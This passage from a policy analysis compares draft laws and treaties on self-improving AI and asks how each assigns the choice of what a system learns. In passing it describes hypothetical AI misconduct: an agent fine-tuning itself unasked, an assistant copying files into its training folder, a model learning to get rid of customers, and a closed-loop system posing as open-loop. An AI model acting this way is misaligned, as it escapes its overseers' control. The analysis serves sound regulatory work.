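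The researchers could still be responsible for such violations, especially once they had seen the first few. A head teacher who gives the school librarian a budget and says "buy whatever the children will read" has not chosen any of the books. But if the librarian bought horror novels last year that gave the youngest children nightmares, and the head teacher gives the same instruction again, the parents will have good reason to complain to both of them.

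## How existing and proposed texts assign the choice

Scientists, campaigners and legislators have written rules about AI systems that improve themselves. These include the Beijing red line, a campaigners' plan called *A Narrow Path*, a draft treaty, and three bills introduced in the US Congress. Any of these bills not passed before a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

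Some of these texts name the AI system as the actor. Others refer to who wrote the software, how much computation a training run uses, what a system can do, or whether a person checked the work.

### Rules that name the system

Under the full Beijing red line, no system may "be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. The words "be able to" mean that the rule covers what a system could do as well as what it has done. If the support assistant could add files to its own training folder without anyone's permission, it might cross the line before it had copied any conversations. An inspector could then check the assistant's permissions instead of working out who made a past choice. This fits IDAIS's demand, in the same statement, that developers show their systems will not cross the lines.

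The inspector would still have to decide what counts as the assistant improving "itself". In Arthur Samuel's view, the nightly job is something people do to the assistant, so it does not give the assistant the ability to improve itself.

The IDAIS rule also covers the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a developer could not avoid it by having a system train a separate successor. The rule would probably not affect the Athanor project, because its agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and trained a much weaker model. They would have needed human approval and assistance to train a model as capable as Opus 5.5.

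The red line requires human assistance as well as approval. Athanor's operator approved the whole campaign but left every research decision to the agents. Read strictly, the rule would forbid a fully automated improvement even if a person had read and approved every change. It is unclear whether anyone assists with the nightly job. The staff who settle difficult cases supply the correct answers, but they are trying to help customers and may not know that the assistant learns from them.

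The second text that names the system is a Senate bill, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) uses self-modification to help define "artificial superintelligence". A system meets the definition if it has all three of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

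- it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human performance in most domains;
- it might be able to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" and plausibly escape human control by doing so.

"Independently" could mean that nobody is involved at the time, or that the system is not following a rule that people wrote. The nightly job is independent only in the first sense. The bill's definition of AI supports that sense, because it covers technology that makes predictions or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Under this definition, even a superintelligence works towards objectives that people defined, so "independently" can hardly require a system to set its own.

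The support assistant is not a superintelligence in either sense, since it falls far short of human performance in most domains. The bill would require developers of systems whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and fine them at least $1 million a day if they refused, but it would not ban self-modification. The programme would help Congress assess whether AI systems could become superintelligent, so a mistake about the word "independently" might distort a report to Congress, but it would not make any training run illegal. The Office of Sen. Blackburn has drafted a broader AI bill, part of which uses the same section headings, so the approach may outlast S. 2938.

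Another definition in S. 2938 is more useful for attribution. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that changes its operating rules or safety constraints "without authorization", or that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. An agent that starts fine-tuning itself unasked would fit this description, but the nightly job would not, because the designers intended it and the retailer switched it on. An inspector applying the definition needs to know what people authorised, which may be on record. The weakness is that a broad instruction, such as telling an agent to improve itself in any way it can, gives the agent almost unlimited scope.

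### Rules that depend on who wrote the software

*A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, includes the condition "No AIs improving other AIs". When a reader objected that this was too onerous, one of the plan's authors replied that it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. The author expected this limit to exempt most harmless software.

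The reader answered, correctly, that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today would also be found systems, because an optimisation method found their weights. The same is true of a spam filter that learned from labelled emails.

However, the plan's condition restricts what found systems may do, and ChatGPT can suggest a recipe without improving another AI. The objection is right that the condition would be onerous, but it would burden AI developers more than the public, because coding assistants are found systems and the companies that build AI already use them to write most of their code. The reader also argued that any version of the condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful.

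A rule based on origin has the clear advantage that developers cannot use a broad instruction to excuse improvements made by a found system. Under such a rule, it does not matter that people told the system to make them.

But many systems have more than one origin. In the nightly job, a human-written program sorts conversations by scores from a model found by mathematical optimisation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes new code for a coding agent. People did not write that code, and optimisation did not find it, at least not directly. A definition that contrasts human-written software with found systems has no obvious place for the growing amount of software written by AI systems.

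#### The EU's line between AI and other software

The European Union's AI Act also considers who wrote a program's rules, but it does so to help decide whether the program counts as AI. One of its recitals excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, give examples such as a database search for customers who bought a certain product last month. A chess program is also excluded if it searches through possible moves and rates positions by a formula that people wrote, while the spam filter counts as AI.

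The retailer's ranking program is much like the database search, since it sorts records by a number. But the retailer could not use this program to exempt the whole assistant from the Act, because the exclusion requires rules set solely by people, and the assistant's behaviour also depends on weights that came from training. If everything a computer did counted as following human rules, as one might conclude from Douglas Hartree's argument, the exclusion would cover every learning system and the Act would regulate almost nothing.

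The guidelines also come close to distinguishing between choosing a particular item and choosing a description that items must fit. The Commission treats a system as having some independence if it can generate an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". By this test, the selection is partly independent, because the retailer's designers specified how to find the hundred conversations but nobody specified conversation 4,812.

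Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a system counts as AI does not always depend on whether its knowledge came from humans. Early medical expert systems count, even though doctors supplied their knowledge, because they drew conclusions from it. A program that predicts how long a support request will take by averaging past requests does not count because the Commission considers it too simple, even though it technically learns from data.

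The European Union can tolerate some imprecision in this definition because the Act imposes no obligations for most systems that meet it. If a ban used the same definition, each doubtful case would raise the question of whether someone had broken the law.

### When a weapon "selects" a target

Arms negotiators have argued for years about a similar problem. US military policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Suppose a drone circles an area and dives at any radar whose signal matches one on a stored list. The people who made the list chose the kinds of radar to attack, but they may not know that a particular radar exists until the drone has destroyed it.

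On one view, people selected the target when they described it. On the other, the drone selected it, because nobody had picked out that specific radar. A guided missile is a simpler case, since a pilot can choose a specific tank and the missile only has to follow it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross treats a weapon as autonomous if its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. By this standard even a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, because the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it. Including landmines serves the purpose of the rule, since not knowing who will be hit is a large part of what makes them dangerous.

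Applied to training data, the same standard would mean that the nightly program selects conversation 4,812. It would also mean that a random sampler selects its sample, although not knowing which conversations a sampler has drawn is usually not dangerous. A broad meaning of "select" therefore suits weapons law better than it suits a ban on self-improving AI. In both fields, people can still be responsible when a machine makes the selection. A commander, for example, can be responsible for an attack without having known which radar the drone would hit.

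### Rules that count computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that mostly avoids assigning the choice to anyone. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which include its weights. The definition covers "iterative self-play or curriculum training", so it applies whether a person, a program or the model itself chose the practice material.

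Article IV of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would regulate training runs by the number of operations they use. Runs of fewer than 10²² operations would need no approval. Countries would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to an international agency in advance, and the agency could refuse them. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³.

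The support assistant would be nowhere near these limits. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the assistant has 7 billion weights and the hundred conversations contain 1,000 tokens each, a night's training takes about

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

At that rate, it would take about 6,500 years to reach 10²².

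For a much larger system, the result could depend on what counts as one run. Suppose a model with a trillion weights trains on a billion tokens every night, using about 6 × 10²¹ operations each time. If each night is a separate run, the developer never needs approval. If all the nights count as one run, the total passes the reporting threshold on the second night and the limit for further training on the seventeenth. A rule that counts operations doesn't require anyone to determine who chose the data, but someone still has to decide where one run ends and the next begins.

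The treaty also provides that unauthorised development exceeding its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a developer or a system had that aim.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that MIRI wants to restrict training itself because engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour by hand, and nobody can manually adjust its weights to give it a particular goal. If that is right, a rule based on what designers chose would be a poor guide to what the system might do.

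The main gap is in changes that do not alter the weights. If the support assistant saves a note for later conversations, it may behave differently from then on, but it has not optimised any parameters. An agent that rewrote the code around a fixed language model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, would not be doing a training run either.

*Article VIII* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty would also let the agency control or ban research that improves the methods used to create the most advanced models. These methods include data curation and data generation, so research on a better rule for selecting data could be restricted even if nobody used the rule in a large training run. The definition has a similar gap, since it leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in development methods would make their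 agreement less effective.

The treaty also does not treat an unrequested training run as worse than a planned one. An AI agent could secretly fine-tune a small model and stay within the limits, while a university team could break them by training a large model with everyone's approval. This makes sense if the aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but the treaty would be a poor way to catch a system that has begun to act without permission.

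### Rules about what a system can do

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by capability. A system would count if it could match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition would apply whether engineers designed the capability, the system acquired it through its own practice, or nobody noticed it developing.

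The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department sets rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938.

The bill's list of warning signs, which its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", again raises the question of whether the system or its designers choose what it learns. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these signs include a system's capacity to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits.

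If nightly retraining counts as a system modifying its own functions, the retailer's support assistant might be illegal to own. If instead the designers modify it, the assistant does not have that trait, and perhaps no system ever could. This problem affects the bill's list of precursors but not its definition of superintelligence.

Another trait on the list, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, depends much less on attribution. A system that can do AI research has this capacity whether or not it works on itself or was told to. Reason criticizes the bill for mentioning recursive self-improvement only once and never defining it. That would be a serious flaw if the ban depended on the term, but this trait can be applied without it.

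The research trait's breadth is a problem. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built.

### Work that nobody reviewed

The third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would require some developers to disclose information but would ban nothing. A federal agency could agree to test an advanced AI system before its release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how extensively AI had been used to develop the system. The disclosure could include an estimate of how much of that use took place "without human review" and an explanation of how the developer made the estimate. Developers that did not sign such an agreement would not have to disclose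 this information under the bill.

In his office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Rep. George Whitesides says that the bill would help the government understand "who is actually training and improving these models". The bill would collect information about whether a person looked at a change, which a company can check in its records even if nobody can agree on who made the change.

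Developers cannot comply with this measure by giving a broad instruction, because telling an agent to improve a model by any means does not count as reviewing what the agent then does.

The result depends heavily on what counts as review, which the bill does not define. In the nightly job, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each conversation would need over three hours a night, or about 1,200 hours a year, while someone could read the ranking rule in an afternoon. All of the training counts as reviewed if reading the rule is enough, and none of it does if somebody has to read the conversations. A high rate of review also would not prove that people were in control, because a person can be part of a process and have almost no influence on the result, as Douer and Meyer found with weapon operators.

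### Five cases and a spam filter

Three of the five cases are familiar: the support assistant that retrains every night, a program that learns a game by playing itself, and a model that writes its own training data. In the fourth, an agent starts fine-tuning itself without being asked. In the fifth, the assistant saves notes such as "older kettles need the longer descaling cycle", and a program shows them to the model in later conversations. A spam filter that retrains whenever users report a message as spam is a useful check on all the rules, because hardly anybody wants to ban it.

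The Beijing red line gives extreme results under either of the two simplest ways of assigning the choice. If everything that follows from the designers' rules counts as the designers' choice, no AI system ever improves itself, and the red line permits all six cases. These include the agent's unrequested fine-tuning, because people also wrote the training procedure that produced the agent's behaviour.

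If a system counts as making every choice that its learned state affects, all six systems improve themselves. That includes the spam filter, because its current errors determine how much it learns from each message. Users help it learn by reporting spam, but they are not approving a change to the filter. The red line therefore forbids the filter, unless its designers' original decision counts as approval for all later updates.

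If the original decision counted, the spam filter and the nightly job would be exempt from the ban. But so would an agent whose developer told it to improve itself in any way it could and then left it unsupervised. A broad human-written rule can therefore excuse any improvement. If the improvement is attributed to the designers, the ban does not apply, and if it is attributed to the system, the designers approved it in advance. Either way, developers have a reason to write vague instructions, because permission to do "anything useful" covers more than a list of ten permitted changes.

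Judging choices level by level gives more sensible results. The table compares these with the results of three rules that depend on something else. The last column covers the case where a developer of advanced AI used the same method.

| Case | Does the system improve itself, if choices are judged level by level? | Does a found system do the improving? (*A Narrow Path*) | Is it a training run? (MIRI's draft treaty) | Is it AI development without human review? (Monitoring Act) |
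|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns from users' reports | No | No, a human-written program retrains it | Yes, but too small to need approval | Probably not, since users supply the labels |
| Nightly retrained assistant | No, designers chose the rule and no one chose the items | Partly, through its confidence scores | Yes, but too small to need approval | Arguably, if nobody reads the conversations |
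| Self-play | No, for the same reason | Partly, as its own opponent | Yes, and approval depends on size | Arguably, if nobody studies the games |
| Self-written training data | Yes, if training has taught it to write data for its effect | Yes | Yes, and approval depends on size | Yes, if nobody reads the data |
| Agent that starts fine-tuning unasked | Yes | Yes | Yes, and approval depends on size | Yes |
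| Saved memory notes | Yes, if it chooses notes for their effect on later work | Yes, if a note counts as an improvement | No | Perhaps, if writing a note counts as development |

The second column is based on a broad reading of "No AIs improving other AIs" that includes a system that changes only itself. The word "other", taken literally, might exempt such a system, which would be a strange result for a plan to prevent superintelligence.

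Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers more than its purpose requires, and under-inclusive if it misses something its purpose requires. The Beijing red line is so under-inclusive under the first attribution that it has no effect, and it is over-inclusive under the second. MIRI's definition of a training run also covers the spam filter, but the threshold makes this harmless. Its under-inclusion is more serious, because it leaves out the notes at any scale. A company could give an agent millions of notes, along with better tools and instructions for using them, without carrying out a training run as MIRI defines it.

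Level-by-level attribution would also require an inspector of self-written data to find out whether the model had learned to write material for its effect on training. In the SEAL experiments, the model started learning to do this partway through, when the outer loop began rewarding self-edits that helped. A model might therefore go from lawful to unlawful during a project, even if its permissions stayed the same.

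### The case for a ban, and the case against

The main argument for banning self-improvement is that it could be very fast. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do AI research, a feedback loop might produce much more capable systems within months or a couple of years. In 2025, they cited independent experts whose median forecasts for such automation ranged from 2028 to 2033. Governments might not have time to respond to each new system, so supporters of a ban want a rule in place before the loop starts.

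The argument grew stronger in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in research. The next day, Reason reports, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He has since proposed a short bill on RSI alone, which might attract Republican votes.

Some people who build AI also support restrictions. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who thinks that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking personally, called a ban on developing superintelligence a positive change.

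Reason's main objection is that the Sanders–Casar bill would punish people for what a system could do, not for harm it had done. Supporters can reply that a ban is meant to act before harm occurs, because compensation afterwards may be enough for a burn from a kettle but not for the disempowerment of humanity.

Reason's objection to the criminal penalties is stronger. Under the bill, reckless or intentional violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. A developer might honestly believe that scheduled retraining is a change made by the designers, while a prosecutor argues that the system is modifying its own functions. The same disagreement would do little harm under S. 2938, which uses similar language only to define a subject for testing.

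Some people share the sponsors' fears but disagree with their remedy. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that the sponsors deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar also said that no other industry leaves safety to voluntary commitments.

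Reason criticises the bill's breadth because it would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors may intend this, since they argued for the bill by describing what today's models can do. But that defence works only for the trait about automating AI research. On one reading of "modify its own functions", the bill would also outlaw a support assistant that practises on questions about kettles, though neither side is worried about such a system.

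## Ways to write the rule so that it can be applied

Drafters can make a self-modification ban easier to apply by tying it to something an inspector can check. The rule could require a plan filed in advance, or a person's approval for each update. It could restrict certain feedback loops, or put a duty on developers regardless of who chose what the system learned. Or it could still depend on who chose, but assign the burden of proof.

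### Approving a range of changes in advance

A pre-approved range is a set of future changes that a regulator or operator has authorised in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses such ranges for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before it makes a significant change to a device. Under a December 2022 law, it can make the change without reapplying if the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the agency has already authorised, as Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) explains.

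The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, describes the three parts of a plan:

- a description of the modifications, which sets out what the manufacturer intends the software to become;
- a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

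The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for the same three things. A plan can include updates that software makes automatically, and the FDA suggests "boundaries or guardrails" that define the permitted range for these updates.

The webinar's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to work faster, provided that the share of real lesions it finds and the share of healthy tissue it correctly ignores both stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight to hospitals. If the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan did not include that change and the dose could affect safety.

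The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, which need a new assessment after any "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exception survived the amendments of July 2026. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so the exception does not cover changes to the functions themselves.

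The manufacturer chooses a description of future changes, and both regulators treat whatever fits it as part of the manufacturer's product, without asking who chose a particular training example. In the EU, the provider signs a declaration that the system complies with the Act and, by doing so, "shall assume responsibility" for its compliance. In the United States, a device can be legally "adulterated and misbranded" if its manufacturer departs from the plan, and the FDA guidance mentions seizure as a possible response.

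A plan for the retailer's support assistant could allow nightly retraining on 100 low-confidence conversations, with a test on 1,000 fixed questions after each update. If the plan compares each version with the previous night's and allows a loss of 0.1 percentage points each time, the assistant's score could fall 36.5 points in a year without breaking the plan. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device, which prevents this gradual decline.

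#### Where a range fails

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can decide strategically how broad to make their first assessment. A range that allows "any change that improves performance" would restrict a system no more than telling an agent to improve itself by any means. The FDA can reject a plan that broad, and it advises manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test. The EU's protection is weaker because providers assess their own systems in most of the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, including employment. A company that sells hiring software could therefore both write the range and approve it.

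A change can also stay within its range and still cause trouble elsewhere. CERRE imagines a hospital with AI systems from four vendors. The first system estimates each patient's surgical risk. The second advises on anaesthetic doses, and the third raises an alarm if a patient gets worse after the operation. Both use the first system's risk scores, and the alarm is less sensitive for patients with low scores. The first vendor then retrains its model on newer patients, under an approved plan, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the other vendors tested their systems with the old scores, so the alarm may now work less well, although nobody has changed it and the first vendor has kept to its plan.

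Pre-approval works best for a narrow task with a stable measure of success, such as finding lesions. It works much less well for open-ended research agents, because nobody can list in advance the changes they might make. Even for medical devices, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the AI Act and the EU's medical-device rules apply together when a device keeps learning.

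### Approving each update

The Beijing red line requires "explicit human approval", which could mean that a person must approve every update. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report on a two-day workshop where 20 participants discussed how to reduce the risks of automated AI research. They note that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

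Their recommendations suggest what meaningful approval would require. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI agents do most of the work, and should inspect training data for signs of sabotage. They should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A company that releases a new model twice a year could give a team several weeks to meet this standard, so individual approval suits large, infrequent updates.

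It works badly for the retailer's nightly job. Reading the hundred conversations at two minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and shows only whether those conversations are fit for training. To check whether the rule left out better ones, a reviewer would have to read all 10,000, which would take about 333 hours, or a full working day for 42 people.

The reviewer would also have little reason to stay alert. If one settled record in a thousand contains a mistake, about 90% of the nightly batches contain none. A reviewer who approved every batch unread would therefore usually be right, and the retailer might take months to notice.

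People can also trust a machine too much because they trust whoever built it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Robinette and others, which found that people in an emergency would follow a robot into further danger because they assumed capable, responsible designers had built it. The retailer's reviewer might also assume that the ranking program had a good reason for picking a conversation. The problem probably gets worse as machines improve, as it does in Douer and Meyer's model of weapon operators.

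A regulator could test how well the reviewer checks the data by adding faulty records to the batches, then removing them before training. If the reviewer catches 19 out of 20, the retailer has some evidence that a person is controlling the quality of the data. If the reviewer catches only two, a signed approval form provides very little evidence of that.

Some problems can't be found by reading the training data, however carefully. For example, one model passed a liking for owls to another through number sequences, and no reviewer could have detected it by reading them. Approval should therefore also depend on how the updated model behaves in tests. A person can read a page of test results in a few minutes, but the results only cover what somebody thought to test.

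### Banning feedback without a person in the loop

Control engineers call a system closed-loop if its outputs feed back into it as inputs, and open-loop if they do not. A toaster on a timer is open-loop, because it heats for two minutes however brown the bread gets. A thermostat is closed-loop, because the heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures.

Worley argues in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* that open-loop AI is less likely to threaten humanity's survival. An open-loop system cannot use the results of its actions to improve, so somebody else has to improve it, which gives a person a chance to apply judgement. Worley therefore proposes restricting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop, and roughly guesses that such a moratorium would make us 20% safer.

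The proposal has the advantage that an inspector can often find a feedback path on a diagram of the system, without asking whose reasons explain a selection. But Worley lists five problems with it:

- no system is truly open-loop, because its outputs affect the world and the world affects its inputs;
- two or more open-loop systems can combine into a closed-loop one;
- a system can look open-loop at one level and be closed-loop at another, as when a language model's weights stay fixed but it uses memory to change its behaviour;
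- a closed-loop AI could pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it;
- people will go on improving open-loop AIs, which could still become dangerous.

The second problem would be easy to exploit. One company could sell the retailer a program that ranks conversations, and another could sell it a retraining service. The whole loop would exist only once the retailer connected the two products, so a ban would have to apply to whoever connects them.

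A reply to the essay objects that closed-loop AI is already widely used. Factories have used it to control manufacturing since the mid-1990s, in some cases with neural networks that estimate what is happening inside the equipment. Self-driving cars, drones and advanced heating systems also depend on it. A ban on all closed-loop AI without a person in the loop would shut down a lot of equipment that nobody regards as a step towards superintelligence.

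Drafters could exempt most of this equipment by restricting only loops that make lasting changes. An oven that turns itself down when it gets too hot would be exempt because it has not updated anything. The narrower rule would still cover a self-tuning thermostat and any factory controller that revises its model of the process as it runs. It would also cover the nightly job, unless the staff who settle difficult cases count as the human in the loop, perhaps without knowing it.

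Another commenter proposes calling a loop closed only if an evaluation of the system's performance feeds back into it. This definition would exempt ordinary chatbots, which only reread their own text, but not the factories, whose controllers constantly compare results with targets.

Engineers keep factory control systems safe by limiting how far, how fast and in which direction a controller can change anything. For example, they might let it set a valve anywhere from 20% to 60% open, but move it by no more than two percentage points a minute. Because the range is approved in advance, the controller can make adjustments too quickly for a person to approve each one.

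A ban on closed loops makes most sense for AI systems that train other AI systems, a case Worley singles out. A training run can wait for a person's decision, whereas a factory valve often can't. One critic calls the proposal a "non-starter" because it makes AI safer only by making it less capable. Worley accepts the description and replies that most policy proposals for AI safety do the same.

### A duty that applies whoever made the choice

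The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn create a problem for our ordinary ideas of responsibility. We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If a machine goes on learning after its release, its makers can no longer predict or control all of its behaviour, so blaming them seems unfair. Blaming the machine makes no sense either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

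Matthias's argument is convincing for particular lessons but less so for kinds of lesson. The retailer's designers could have known that the assistant would learn some mistakes, even though they could not have known that it would learn one about kettles. They understood and controlled the decision to release the assistant anyway.

Chan and colleagues hold people responsible even when a system is agentic. They cite the philosopher Trystan Goetze, who describes a gap between engineers and the distant consequences of what they build, but still holds designers accountable however autonomous the system is. Chan and colleagues add that holding individuals accountable is not enough, because commercial pressure and company culture also shape what developers do. This is a good reason to put the duty on companies as well as on the engineer who wrote the ranking rule.

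The EU's 2024 product liability directive already takes this approach to injuries, so the customer with the burn would not have to show that anyone chose conversation 4,812. This kind of duty works best for compensating individual injuries.

Liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth £1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected bill is £10 million. Liability therefore gives it a hundredth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Legislators can respond with compulsory insurance, or with duties that apply before any harm occurs, like the AI Act's declaration of conformity.

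A rule also has to assign its duties to somebody, and under some laws that depends on a human decision. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, then reconfigures it to judge existing employees for promotion. If this is a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the software's legal "provider" and takes on a provider's duties. But a general-purpose agent with access to a company's files might start to do high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. CERRE says the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose is "not well-suited" to this situation. A drafter could close this gap by leaving the duty with the existing provider and the operator until somebody else takes it on.

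### Presuming that an unreviewed update is the system's own

When nobody can tell who made a choice, the law can assign the burden of proof. Under a ban, any update that nobody reviewed could be presumed to be the system's own choice unless the developer shows otherwise.

The AI Act already uses a presumption to classify general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the provider can't demonstrate this, the Commission rejects the argument and the stricter rules apply.

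The rule could presume that no person chose an update unless the developer shows otherwise. This would suit cases where only the developer has the evidence. An inspector who arrives a year after an update can't reconstruct it without the old weights, the data and the instructions that people gave. The developer can easily save all of these, and the presumption would give it a reason to. It would also have a reason to avoid vague instructions, because a developer that told an agent to do "anything useful" would struggle to show that a person had chosen a particular change.

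The law would have to specify what a developer must prove to rebut the presumption. If proving that its staff wrote the training code were enough, every developer would succeed, and the law would in effect adopt Arthur Samuel's view of programmers. A better rule would require the developer to show that a person reviewed the update or that the update fell within limits a person had approved.

A presumption will also sometimes be wrong. If the retailer replaced its ranking rule with a random sampler and lost the records, the law would treat each night's hundred as the system's own selection, although no one selected it. The presumption is tolerable if the result is a fine or an order to stop updating, but much harder to defend if the penalty is prison, because the developer would have to prove its innocence.

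Another risk is that developers would welcome the presumption, hoping that a legal finding that "the system did it" would protect them from blame. The rule should therefore state that such a finding adds to the developer's obligations and removes none of them.

### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below does not come from any bill or treaty. It combines a pre-approved range with individual review, a presumption and a continuing duty. It uses the five questions of the allocation profile to determine who controls each step of learning.

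A rule on lasting changes to AI systems could read: "An operator may let an AI system make lasting changes to itself or another AI system only if a named person has approved this in writing. The approval must state who or what controls each of the following, and within what limits: (a) the objective; (b) the material or changes that may go into an update; (c) how the process selects and scores them; (d) the timing; and (e) the power to refuse or reverse an update. The limits must be specific enough for an inspector to tell whether an update falls within them. Permission to improve a system by any means is not an approval. If an update could change the objective, the standard for a correct answer or successful change, or the power to refuse updates, a person must review it before it takes effect. The regulator will presume that an update was unapproved unless the operator's records show that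 it met these conditions. The developer and the operator remain responsible for every update, whoever or whatever chose it."

The clause does not forbid a system from writing its own training material. An approval under paragraph 2 could state that the model invents its own exercises, as in Absolute Zero. Paragraph 4 is stricter about the objective and the standard of success, so that it covers cases like the assistant that learned to get rid of customers.

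A real law would also need a threshold, so that the owner of a spam filter would not have to keep a file on it. The threshold should depend on what the system can do, because one based on the amount of computation would miss what a system learns by saving notes.

#### The support assistant

To comply, the retailer would have to write down the choices it has so far left to the designers. The objective is to match how staff settled each case, using only the day's conversations with customers. Once a night, the program selects the hundred conversations with the lowest confidence. A named manager can restore the previous night's weights, and the job stops automatically if the assistant gets fewer than 900 of the 1,000 test questions right.

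Paragraph 4 does not require anyone to review each night's update, because retraining doesn't alter the staff's records, which determine which answers are correct. Every update does change the assistant's confidence scores, which determine what it trains on next. If paragraph 4 had applied to any change in "scoring", the retailer would have had to review every update.

Tuesday's update would therefore be lawful even though nobody had read conversation 4,812. The clause doesn't stop the mistake in that record from getting through, and a customer might still burn a hand, but under paragraph 6 the retailer and the designers could not blame the assistant.

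If the assistant began to copy files into its own training folder, the next update that used them would break the limit on material. The inspector would need only the approval and the log to show this. The retailer would have to stop the updates whether the assistant was choosing what to learn or just saving files out of habit, though finding out which would still take an experiment.

#### A chatbot that checks its own facts

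A comment on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* presents a harder case by describing how a chatbot might learn from its own conversations. After each session, a program splits the chatbot's answers into separate factual claims, such as the date of a general's order. AI agents research each claim in trusted sources, or write a program to check it. Training then moves the chatbot towards the answers the agents found.

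| Step | Support assistant | Fact-checking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Designers: match the settled cases | Designers: state facts correctly |
| Material | Customers' conversations | The chatbot's own claims |
| Selecting and scoring | Designers' program, using the model's confidence | AI agents that research each claim |
| Standard for a correct answer | Staff's records | Whatever the agents conclude |
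| Timing | Every night | After each session |

According to the comment, people design this loop and choose its purpose, but the loop can also preserve errors. If the research agents accept a false fact, the chatbot will learn it, and a system that filters its training data by the same method will then throw out the true version that could have corrected it.

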